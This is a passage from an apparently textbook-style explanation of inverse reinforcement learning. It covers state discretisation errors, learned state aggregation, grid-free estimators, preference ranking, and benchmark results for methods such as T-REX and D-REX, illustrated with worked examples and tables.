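The courier's map has only a handful of states, but a real cyclist's position and speed can each take any value within a range. MaxEnt IRL, as described so far, needs a finite list of states because it stores a soft value and a visitation count for every state and adds them up on each pass. With continuous states, the sums become integrals, which usually have no formula. The common solution is state discretisation, which divides the continuous range into cells and treats each cell as one state. Preference ranking makes no such passes, but it can suffer from some of the same discretisation errors if it assigns rewards to cells.

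### Building the grid

*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for a close relative of MaxEnt IRL. The method gives trajectories the same exponential probabilities but takes the reward as known and infers which regions the demonstrator must avoid. The main example is a pendulum with a motor at its base.

1. **Choose the variables and their ranges.** The pendulum has an angle between 0 and 2π and an angular velocity between −6 and 6 radians per second. Ranges can come from knowledge of the system or from the recorded behaviour.
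2. **Divide each range into bins.** Ten bins for each variable make 100 cells. The motor's torque also needs a finite list of values, and Stocking and colleagues used nine.
3. **Assign the data to cells.** Each recorded state goes into the cell that contains it.
4. **Find the transitions between cells.** Stocking and colleagues start the pendulum at the centre of each cell, apply each torque for a fixed time and see where it lands. A researcher who lacks the equations of motion can count recorded moves instead. If $n(c,a,c')$ is the number of times action $a$ led from cell $c$ to cell $c'$, the estimate is
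$$\hat T(c'\mid c,a)=\frac{n(c,a,c')}{\sum_{c''}n(c,a,c'')}.$$
5. **Give each cell a reward.** This can be a separate number for every cell, or a weighted sum of the cell's average features.

In *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Geng, Nassif and Manzanares (2023) define a cell's reward as the average reward of its states, weighted by how often each state occurs in the data.

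*Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2020) compares equal-width bins with quantile bins, which each hold the same number of visits. Quantile bins are narrow where the agent goes often, typically near the start, and wide elsewhere, so they give finer detail where there are more data to support it. Their drawback is that a danger the demonstrator stays well away from will probably fall inside a wide bin.

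### How quickly the cells multiply

Twenty bins per variable give 400 cells for two variables and 160,000 for four. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so it needs $20^{14}$ cells, or about $1.6\times10^{18}$. Storing one eight-byte number per cell would take 13 million terabytes.

Computing time can grow even faster, because a full pass may have to consider every pair of cells. Doubling the number of bins per variable multiplies the number of pairs by 16 with two variables and by 268 million with 14. Most physical systems can reach only a few nearby cells in one step, which saves much of this work but doesn't reduce the number of cells.

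Rawat and Rust report a lower bound that applies to every possible algorithm. To approximate the value function to within $\varepsilon$, the number of operations in the worst case grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s+d_a},$$

where $d_s$ is the number of continuous state variables and $d_a$ the number of continuous action variables. For a system with two state variables and one action variable, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 32. For the robot arm with seven motors, it multiplies the bound by 34 billion. MaxEnt IRL has to solve such a problem at every gradient step.

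The bound describes the hardest problems of each size. Rawat and Rust note that problems with few possible actions may be easier, and that researchers have proposed replacing the grid with randomly drawn points. Researchers still disagree about whether random points help in general.

### What goes wrong in a corridor

Suppose a person walks along a corridor 1 metre long in steps of 0.01 metres, and an observer divides the corridor into 20 cells, each 0.05 metres wide. The walker stays in the same cell on four steps out of five. The recorded moves therefore give a 0.2 probability of reaching the next cell on each step, so steady motion looks random. The predicted crossing time averages 100 steps with a standard deviation of 20, whereas the walker always takes exactly 100.

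This can distort the recovered reward. Suppose the exit closes after 100 steps, reaching it gives a reward of 2, and the person decides once, at the start, whether to set off or stay put for a reward of 0. A Boltzmann-rational person sets off 88% of the time. On the grid, someone who sets off makes the 20 necessary moves in time with a probability of only 0.54, so the reward for the exit must be 3.7 to explain the same choices. The distortion is worse if the observer matches the recorded outcomes instead. The person reached the exit in 88% of trials, but no policy on the grid can reach it in more than 54%, so the fitted reward grows without limit.

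Computing the moves from cell centres causes the opposite problem. A step of 0.01 from the centre stays inside the cell, so the walker never reaches another cell. The observer could let each transition stand for five steps, which carries the walker exactly one cell forward, but no single time step suits people who walk at different speeds.

Suppose broken glass at 0.42 has a reward of −10 and every other spot has a reward of 0. The cell from 0.40 to 0.45 contains five of the walker's spots, so its average reward is −2. A walker who goes straight through still gets the right total, because five steps at −2 make −10. But a walker who stands on the glass gets −2 per step instead of −10, and one who stands safely beside it in the same cell gets −2 instead of 0.

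The average also depends on which spots people visit. If the demonstrators always hop from 0.41 to 0.43, every recorded visit to the cell is to a safe spot, and the cell looks harmless. A machine that learns from these visits may walk over the glass. Stocking and colleagues deal with a related problem by recording every candidate region the pendulum passes through between one cell and the next, so a simulated agent can't skip over a forbidden region. This method works if the researcher already has a list of places where the hazard might be.

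*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) gives a condition under which merging states does little harm. Any two states in a cell must lie within a small distance $\phi$ of each other, and rewards must change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, with a similar limit on transition probabilities. Rewards within a cell then differ by at most $L\phi$. If the reward rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the corridor, $L$ is 1 and the difference is at most 0.05. At the glass, the reward drops by 10 within 0.01, so $L$ is at least 1,000 and $L\phi$ is at least 50, too loose a bound to be useful.

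Merging states can also break the Markov property. A person who entered a cell four steps ago will leave it on the next step, and a person who has just entered will not, but the grid gives both a 0.2 probability of leaving. The error is larger if people walk in both directions and the grid records only position, because a person who has been walking right then seems as likely to move to the cell on the left as to the one on the right. Adding direction to the state fixes this but doubles the number of cells.

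Cells 0.01 wide would remove all these errors in the corridor, because every step would lead to a new cell. But smaller cells contain less data. With 10,000 recorded steps, 20 cells get 500 visits each, enough to estimate a probability of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.018. If a second variable raises the number of cells to 400, each gets 25 visits and the standard error is 0.08. A third variable leaves about one visit per cell.

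### Bus engines: one variable, two grids

The best-known grid in this literature has a single variable. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into bins so that a computer could solve the decision problem. With 90 bins, an IBM PC took about a minute to solve it.

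In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) rebuilt the data with 90 bins of 5,000 miles and with 175 narrower bins. His counts for one group of buses, with 4,292 monthly records, show the corridor's first error in real data and are the basis for the last two rows of this table.

| | 90 bins | 175 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Months in which the bus stays in the same bin | 39% | 12% |
| Average monthly mileage implied by the bins | 3,090 | 3,110 |
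| Standard deviation implied by the bins | 2,560 | 1,720 |

Both columns describe the same buses and journeys. The wider bins barely change the average but make monthly mileage look about 50% more variable. An analyst using the wider bins would therefore overestimate the uncertainty Zurcher faced.

With 90 bins, the fitted reward for replacing an engine is −10.1, and each bin of mileage adds 0.0023 to the monthly cost of keeping it. Halving the bin width would roughly halve this cost per bin even if Zurcher's preferences were the same, so costs from different grids are comparable only when converted to costs per mile.

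Data can be assigned to the wrong bins. Ferrall found that about ten of the 4,292 monthly moves appeared to belong in a different category from the one Rust had used. In his replication, the p-value for the hypothesis that Zurcher ignored the future rose from 0.053 to 0.078. Another version of the study, in the replication archive for *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reports modest differences in the estimates and essentially the same p-values, so the evidence that these few records matter is weak. In 1987, Rust had acknowledged a referee's broader point that the choice of grid might affect the statistical properties of the estimates. The referee suggested using more grid points as the sample grows, and Rust called this an important area for further research.

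### How the recovered reward changes with the bins

Geng and colleagues tested how the number of bins affects the estimated reward in a simulated version of the bus problem, where they knew the true reward. They fitted the reward by Rust's maximum-likelihood method, which for a linear reward is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL. They compared ordinary bins, which group states with similar values, with groups that an algorithm had learned from the data. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward parameters.

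| Number of cells | Ordinary bins | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.254 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 1.569 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Increasing the number of ordinary bins from 5 to 100 cut the error by a factor of more than 1,000. Increasing it again to 1,000 raised the error slightly, which is what we would expect if 100 bins already remove most of the error from merging states and the remaining error comes from having too few visits per cell. In both columns, this rise is larger than the spread that Geng and colleagues report for either figure. Without any grouping, the error was 0.199, far higher than with 50 bins.

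The number of bins matters more for some estimators than for others. Geng and colleagues also tried ordinary bins with an IRL method that uses neural networks, and its error stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 with anywhere from 5 to 1,000 bins.

For the pendulum, the time step mattered as much as the number of cells. On the 10-by-10 grid, Stocking and colleagues got poor results with steps of 0.2 seconds because the simulated agent often couldn't reach a new cell. Gravity and the motor together can change the speed by at most 0.6 radians per second in that time, which is half the width of a cell. A pendulum that starts from a cell's centre therefore never reaches a different speed cell, and a slow one stays in the same cell.

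With a suitable time step and nine demonstrations, the method ranked the true forbidden region among the five most likely on grids of 100 to 1,600 cells. Predictions of the pendulum's movement improved up to about 900 cells, but the inference hardly improved beyond 400. This is encouraging for coarse grids, although picking one region out of 100 is easier than measuring a reward. The method also worked on a pendulum of variable length, which has four state variables. With 2,500 cells, the computation took about five minutes on one processor core.

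The same problem occurs in mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the usual version, speeds range from −0.07 to 0.07, so a 20-by-20 grid has speed cells 0.007 wide. The engine and the slope together change the speed by at most 0.0035 per step, again half a cell. If a researcher computes the moves from cell centres, a car that starts slowly can never pick up speed. No reward at the top of the hill could then explain how a demonstrator gets there. Counting recorded moves avoids this problem, as does repeating each action for several steps.

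### Learning which states to merge

Ordinary bins group states that have similar measurements, even if those measurements have no effect on behaviour. Geng and colleagues instead group states in which the agent faces similar choices. They first estimate the soft $Q$ values with a neural-network version of IRL. A clustering algorithm then merges states whose $Q$ values are close for every action, and a final step fits the reward on the merged states. The distance between two states is

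$$d(s,s')=\max_a\,|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|.$$

In a small test, they added a second state variable that had no effect on rewards or transitions. Ordinary bins split the states along both variables, but the learned groups ignored the irrelevant one, which eliminated most of the cells. In the corridor, this method could separate the glass from the safe floor around it if the first estimate of $Q$ reflected the difference.

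Geng and colleagues also prove a two-part upper bound on the error in the reward parameters. The first part comes from merging states and shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/k}$ with $n$ groups and $k$ actions. This rate depends on the number of actions and not on the number of state variables, because the clustering compares states only by their $k$ $Q$-values. The second part comes from limited data. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size but grows with the number of groups. The proof assumes, among other things, that every group has enough data for every action and that the first estimate of $Q$ is good.

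The method is somewhat circular because it depends on a first estimate of the $Q$ values, and a researcher with perfect $Q$ values for continuous states would hardly need the groups. But a rough estimate seems to be enough. When Geng and colleagues added noise with half the variance of the $Q$ values, the error with 100 groups was still only 0.004. On real data about which routes airlines enter, the learned groups predicted most airlines' decisions better than ordinary bins did. Nobody knows the airlines' true rewards, so this test can't show whether the recovered rewards were also better.

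States with equal $Q$ values can still have different rewards. A state with a reward of 2 and no later reward has the same value as the hill on route A, which has a reward of −1 and leads to a reward of 3. Merging the two states would not harm predictions of behaviour, but it would hide where the reward comes from.

### Methods that need no grid

Levine and Koltun's 2012 paper, *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximates the total reward near each demonstrated trajectory with a quadratic function of the actions. The integral of the exponential of a quadratic has a formula, so the partition function is easy to compute. Suppose that walking at speed $u$ has a reward of $-\tfrac{k}{2}(u-m)^2$. The model then predicts normally distributed speeds with mean $m$ and variance $1/k$. If a demonstrator's speeds have a standard deviation of 0.1, $k$ must be 100.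 Because the approximation compares a trajectory only with its close neighbours, it works for demonstrations that are only locally optimal, but it cannot be used to explain why the courier prefers route A to route B.

Sampling can cover alternatives that are further away. In 2016 Finn and colleagues introduced guided cost learning, which Rawat and Rust describe as the method that scaled MaxEnt IRL up to continuous problems with many variables. It draws $M$ trajectories from a sampling policy $q$ and estimates the partition function as

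$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that the policy draws some trajectories more often than others. For the courier, the true value of $Z$ is 11.11. If the policy chooses the three routes equally often, the estimate averages 11.11 and converges quickly. If it chooses route A only 1% of the time, a sample of ten draws will miss A about 90% of the time and give an estimate of around 3.8. The policy therefore has to sample the good trajectories reasonably often. Finn and colleagues keep improving the policy while they fit the reward, running a few rounds of reinforcement learning after each update instead of solving for the best policy in full. Snoswell and colleagues suggest a simpler sampling method for the 2008 model, but warn that it may be biased towards short demonstrations.

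Fu and colleagues used adversarial training in 2018. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from those of a policy $\pi$, while the policy learns to produce moves that the classifier cannot tell apart from the demonstrator's. The classifier gives the probability that a move is the demonstrator's as

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

When the two kinds of move are indistinguishable, $D$ is one half and $f$ equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the log-probability "reward" that failed after the flood. Splitting $f$ into two parts is meant to solve this problem. In the split, $g$ represents the reward and $h$ is a shaping potential that accounts for the value of later states. Rawat and Rust report that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. If the reward also depends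 on the action, changes in $g$ and $h$ can cancel each other out.

A known reward for one action can remove this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. The state includes the text of the chapters, which cannot sensibly be divided into bins.

Adversarial training and guided cost learning both require trying out new behaviour, in a simulator or in the world, whereas offline estimators use only recorded moves. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, fit soft $Q$ values offline without estimating transition probabilities. The squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next recorded state includes the random variation between next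 states, so minimising it alone favours $Q$ functions that give all next states similar values. As Rawat and Rust explain, the method subtracts this variation by training a second neural network to estimate the average next value. The reward is then $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted average.

Kang and colleagues prove that the error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Their method matched or beat existing ones on the bus problem, including a version with a very large state space. In their comparison of methods, they call a method "scalable" if it can handle at least $20^{10}$ states, about ten trillion. Their method requires the researcher to know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

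Avoiding the grid doesn't always make the reward more accurate. In Geng and colleagues' bus simulation, the neural-network method without bins had an error of 1.276, while maximum likelihood with 100 ordinary bins had an error of 0.003. They attribute the gap to the amount of data that deep networks need. A fine grid is hard to beat when a problem has one or two variables, but it isn't feasible for the robot arm.

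### Does ranking avoid the problem?

Preference ranking avoids the errors in transitions. A judge who sees one clip in which the agent reaches the corridor's exit and another in which it stays put prefers the first with log-odds of 2, so the fitted reward for the exit is 2 instead of 3.7. To change the cells, the researcher only needs to recount how often each clip visits each cell.

The glass is as much of a problem as before. Two five-step clips can both stay within the cell from 0.40 to 0.45. In the first, the person walks over the glass. In the second, the person hops over it and then waits one step at 0.44. The second clip's total reward is higher by 10, so a judge who adds up rewards will almost always choose it. But if the whole cell has a single reward, the two clips have the same utility whatever that reward is. The model predicts a 50% chance for each, and the loss stays at 0.693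 per answer no matter how many people the researcher asks.

Comparisons with clips from other cells give the cell a reward, but the size of that reward depends on which clips the researcher shows. Clips of people walking through push it towards −2, and clips of people hopping over push it towards 0. Demonstrators' visits affect MaxEnt IRL in the same way. The advantage of ranking is that the researcher chooses the clips and can find where a cell needs splitting by looking for pairs on which judges agree but the model predicts even odds.

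Smaller cells need more comparisons, just as they need more demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues proved an error bound for comparisons that grows with the square root of the number of weights. If each cell has its own reward weight, going from 20 cells to 400 would take about 20 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Geng and colleagues' measurements come from behaviour only, so they don't show how many bins are best for rankings.

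A ranking method can also work without cells, as Brown and colleagues' neural network did for simulated robots with continuous positions and speeds. A researcher who then plans on a coarse grid will still get the transition errors. Even with a perfect reward, a mountain car can't climb the hill if it can never speed up on the grid. However, these errors don't affect the reward, so the researcher can plan again on a finer grid without collecting new answers. With MaxEnt IRL, the same mistake would also distort the reward.

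This advantage depends on judges adding up the rewards in each clip. If they compare clips by regret instead, the researcher has to solve decision problems while fitting the reward function, as in MaxEnt IRL, and continuous states cause the same difficulties.

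## Simulations in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, a researcher can write a reward function, hide it from the learning algorithm and compare it with the one the algorithm recovers. A simulated world with finitely many states also avoids the errors that come from dividing continuous states into cells. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built two such worlds and used both preference comparisons and MaxEnt IRL in each.

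Their aim was to learn how much different agents care about human values such as comfort, efficiency and sustainability. (These are values in the everyday sense, unlike the value of a state.) Each human value has its own reward function $R_i$, and an agent's overall reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,R_i(s,a).$$

Comparisons recover the separate reward functions. For example, a judge says which of two trips is more comfortable, ignoring their other qualities. Deep MaxEnt IRL then fits only the weights $w_i$ to an agent's behaviour.

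Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose comparisons for the first stage because behaviour reveals too little about the options an agent rejects.

### What graded comparisons guarantee

The comparisons in this study are graded, and each label gives the exact strength of the preference:

$$y=\frac{e^{G(\tau)}}{e^{G(\tau)}+e^{G(\tau')}},$$

where $G$ is the return for the human value in question. A label of 0.731 means that the two returns differ by $\log(0.731/0.269)$, which is 1.

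Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the fit reaches the lowest possible loss and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories in the data, the learned returns equal the true ones plus a single constant. Without such a chain, each linked group of trajectories could have its own constant. This could happen, for instance, if the judge compares A only with B and C only with D.

They also prove that the learned rewards rank trajectories correctly under any weights if every learned return is the true one plus a constant, or the true one multiplied by a positive factor shared by all the rewards. Scaling only one reward can reverse a ranking, as their own example can illustrate. A short drive through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway drive scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability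 takes the motorway, because it totals −5.4 and the city drive −5.6. If a fit doubled only the efficiency scores, the totals would become −9.6 and −9.2, and the same driver would seem to prefer the city. Noiseless binary comparisons could easily cause this error because they leave each reward's scale undetermined.

These guarantees cover only trajectories in the data. To predict the returns of others, the researcher must also assume something about the reward, for example that it is a weighted sum of $p$ features. Graded comparisons among $p+1$ trajectories can then recover the reward exactly, provided that the table of their feature totals, with a column of ones added, has rank $p+1$. The courier's world has three features, so this requires four routes, and there are only three. Adding a route over two quiet streets would be enough. Its return is 2 and route B's is 1, and it differs from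 route B only in having one more quiet street, so the weight on quiet streets must be 1.

Few people could express how strongly they prefer one trip to another as a number as precise as 0.731. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale and calculating $y$ from the ratings, but that would bring back the problem that judges use the scale differently.

### Firefighters and Roadworld

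The first world, Firefighters, simulates a fire in a high-rise building. Its 1,200 states describe conditions such as the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside and the firefighter's health, and the firefighter chooses among seven actions. The two human values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the risk. Evacuating people earns a proximity reward of 1, but the professionalism reward for doing so falls as the fire grows. The simulated firefighters are Boltzmann-rational and plan over a horizon of 50 actions.

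Roadworld uses part of Shanghai's road network. Its 714 states are road segments, and a driver always takes the best route to a fixed destination. The three rewards are the negatives of fuel use (for sustainability), discomfort (for comfort) and travel time (for efficiency).

For each human value, the researchers generated 10,000 graded comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld, using trajectories from agents that acted at random 80% of the time. They then tested the learned rewards on 1,000 new pairs of trajectories, using several sets of weights. The rewards ranked 100% of the pairs correctly in Roadworld and between 98.7% and 99.5% in Firefighters.

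Roadworld was the easier test because the algorithm received fuel, discomfort and time as features and only had to learn which of them each human value depended on. The Firefighters rewards follow rules that combine several conditions, and the neural network had to learn those rules from the comparisons.

In Firefighters, MaxEnt IRL recovered every weight to within 0.002 for six simulated agents with different priorities, even though it used the slightly inaccurate rewards from the first stage. The combined reward ordered at least 99.2% of new pairs correctly.

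### The right routes from the wrong weights

In Roadworld, MaxEnt IRL reproduced the drivers' behaviour perfectly but often inferred their priorities incorrectly. The table shows six of the ten simulated drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The recovered weights and accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| True weights | Recovered weights | Accuracy on new pairs |
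|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability, but the recovered weights give sustainability 15% of the total. The error in visitation counts was exactly zero for every driver in every run. The learned weights therefore lead to the same routes as the true ones from every starting point, apart from ties.

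Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain the errors by the correlation between sustainability and efficiency, since roads that save fuel tend to save time as well. The simulated costs of three types of road, per unit of length and before scaling, show how this works:

| Road type | Fuel | Discomfort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living street | 25 | 1 | 66.7 |
| Primary road | 12 | 30 | 14.3 |
| Tertiary road | 7 | 8 | 50 |

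A driver who takes a primary road instead of a living street saves both fuel and time, so the choice shows that the driver will put up with discomfort but not which of the two savings the driver wanted. Comfort conflicts with both of the other human values, and its recovered weight was within 0.03 of the true weight for nine of the ten drivers. The largest errors came from assigning some of sustainability's weight to efficiency, or the reverse.

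A choice between a primary and a tertiary road separates fuel from time, because the primary road is faster and the tertiary road uses less fuel. But Roadworld's drivers always take the best route, so each choice only sets a limit on the weights. A driver who takes the primary road must care enough about time to accept the extra fuel and discomfort, and a wide range of weights meets that condition. If the drivers had sometimes taken the second-best route, how often they did so would have shown how close the decision was. The firefighters did vary their choices, which probably helps explain why their weights were recovered so accurately.

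The researchers gave the algorithm each driver's true policy instead of a sample of trips, so there was no sampling error, and more observations of the same drivers wouldn't have corrected the Roadworld weights. The errors in the weights reflect the ambiguity that the identifiability theorems predict for optimal behaviour.

For the first driver, the recovered weights misrank some pairs of equally comfortable trips. The driver always prefers the faster trip, but the recovered weights, 0.447 for time and 0.148 for fuel, favour the slower one whenever it saves more than about three units of scaled fuel for each unit of scaled time it adds. Such pairs were rare enough among the random trips that accuracy stayed at 95%.

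The policy regret is zero on the existing roads. A slow new road that used very little fuel could change that, because a navigation system with the recovered weights might send this driver along it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not test the weights on a changed road network.

The study used comparisons and MaxEnt IRL for different tasks, so it doesn't test one against the other. It used comparisons to recover whole reward functions from thousands of noiseless labels calculated from the true rewards. It used MaxEnt IRL to find only two or three weights, given the rewards from the first stage and the agents' exact policies. Both tasks would be harder with real people.

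The researchers also did not ask the simulated drivers to rank routes by overall preference, which would have tested the two methods on the same task. Their result about $p+1$ trajectories suggests that, with three features, graded answers about four suitable routes would have determined all three weights. A driver indifferent to fuel would have revealed it by choosing the faster of two equally comfortable trips.

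### Ranked demonstrations against imitation

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX, the 2019 method that fits a neural network to ranked demonstrations, more directly against methods that learn from demonstrations alone. To get demonstrations that were poor in varying degrees, they trained simulated robots on the true reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, saved the policy at regular intervals and recorded a trajectory from each saved version. They ranked the trajectories by true return and kept only the worst (for example, 9, 12 or 24 of about 100 for HalfCheetah, a running robot).

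One baseline was behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which infers the demonstrator's actions from the recorded states and copies them. The other was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its actions from the demonstrator's. The table gives the distance each robot travelled. Higher stages used better demonstrations.

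| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

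T-REX beat both rivals in six of the eight cases and the best demonstration in seven. On Hopper it travelled almost as far as an agent trained on the true reward (15.9), but on Ant it fell far short of such an agent's 182. The T-REX robots also received the simulator's built-in penalty for large joint forces, which is part of the true reward but did not by itself make them move forward.

Brown and colleagues used 12 ranked demonstrations for each of eight Atari games and hid the score from the reward network. The table shows the best of three training runs for T-REX.

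| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the predicted returns matched the true ones poorly, but the agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side won clearly. The predicted and true returns agreed much better in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

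Brown and colleagues tested the effect of ranking errors by swapping neighbouring trajectories in the Hopper ranking. Performance stayed fairly good until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. They also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, collecting six answers per pair and using the most common one. These labels were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the labels were least accurate, it scored almost nothing.

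In another test, the researchers ranked the robots' attempts by date instead of using a judge, assuming that later attempts were better. Other researchers have tested this idea in grid worlds. With these rankings, T-REX still beat both rivals in six of the eight cases in the table of distances. Ranking by date works only if the demonstrator is improving and the researcher knows the order of the attempts.

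### Was the contest fair?

T-REX received a full ranking of the demonstrations, which BCO and GAIL did not. The researchers took the order from the true reward, and twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 comparisons. They also chose some of the data for BCO and GAIL by quality. In the robot tests, BCO learned from only the best demonstration, and on Atari, GAIL received ten demonstrations from the best saved policy, with the actions included. The results show that rankings contain useful information, but not that ranking makes better use of the same information than the other methods do.

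GAIL is also an imperfect stand-in for MaxEnt IRL. The two are related, and Brown and colleagues describe GAIL as a leading IRL algorithm, but it returns a policy rather than a reward function. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) class it as imitation learning in *TROFI* for this reason. A policy that matches poor demonstrations will be poor even if training works perfectly. On Atari, training may also have failed, since earlier research had found that adversarial IRL methods did badly there even with near-optimal demonstrations.

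MaxEnt IRL can outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are random. The courier earns 1.58 on average, while a machine that recovers the courier's reward and always takes the best route earns 2. Brown and colleagues argue that MaxEnt IRL, too, ties performance to the demonstrator's, but this is true only when the mistakes are systematic. If a courier who has never discovered the river takes route B on most days and route C on the rest, MaxEnt IRL will assign the highest reward to B. If the courier once rode along the river by accident and a judge ranked that ride first, a ranking method could use the ranking as evidence that B is not the best route.

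A fairer comparison would have used a version of MaxEnt IRL that could use labels. Shiarlis and colleagues had published one in 2016 that matches the feature totals of successful demonstrations while avoiding those of failed ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes another extension, for demonstrators of different quality. The demonstrators share one reward, but each has a separate noise level, or $\beta$, which the analyst can fit together with the reward.

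### Using noise to replace the judge

Later in 2019, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for labels. Their method, D-REX, first copies the demonstrator's policy. It then makes worse versions by replacing a growing share $\epsilon$ of the actions with random ones:

$$\pi_\epsilon(a\mid s)=\epsilon\,U(a)+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{copy}}(a\mid s),$$

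where $U$ gives every action the same probability. D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX. The idea is that features which become rarer as noise increases are probably good, and features which become more common are probably bad.

For the courier, the copied policy earns 1.58 on average, a half-random version earns 1.29 and a fully random one earns 1, so the ranking of policies is correct. Going from the random policy to the copied one raises the average number of steep stretches by 0.089 and riverside stretches by 0.332, and lowers the number of quiet ones by 0.332. At first, these differences misleadingly make hills look attractive. They are the same numbers as in the first gradient step of MaxEnt IRL from zero weights, because both calculations compare the demonstrator with random behaviour. Brown and colleagues point out that some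 earlier versions of MaxEnt IRL, which estimated the partition function from random trajectories, amount to D-REX with a linear reward and a single level of noise.

D-REX needs a demonstrator who does better than chance. A courier who took route C on 80% of days and each of the others on 10% would earn 0.3, less than one who chose routes at random. Adding noise would then improve the rides, so each automatic label would tend to rank the worse ride higher.

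Brown and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator, for a linear reward whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible return by more than

$$\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature totals of the learned policy and the best one, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the reward of any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 to the required shortfall. It is therefore easier to guarantee an improvement on a bad demonstrator than on a good one.

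In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX outperformed standard imitation methods and often beat the demonstrator, without any rankings from people. However, the order of the noise levels doesn't show how much each level worsens performance. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) presents a method that estimates the relationship between noise and performance from the data, and reports results averaging 87.5% better than D-REX's on three robotics tasks.

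### Learning from recorded data alone

T-REX and D-REX train agents in a simulator using the learned reward. Sestini and colleagues studied agents that have only a fixed set of recordings to learn from, such as games by players of mixed ability. Their method, TROFI, ranks some of the recorded trajectories, fits a reward with T-REX and uses it to label every step in the data. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the labelled steps, with a penalty for straying too far from the recorded actions.

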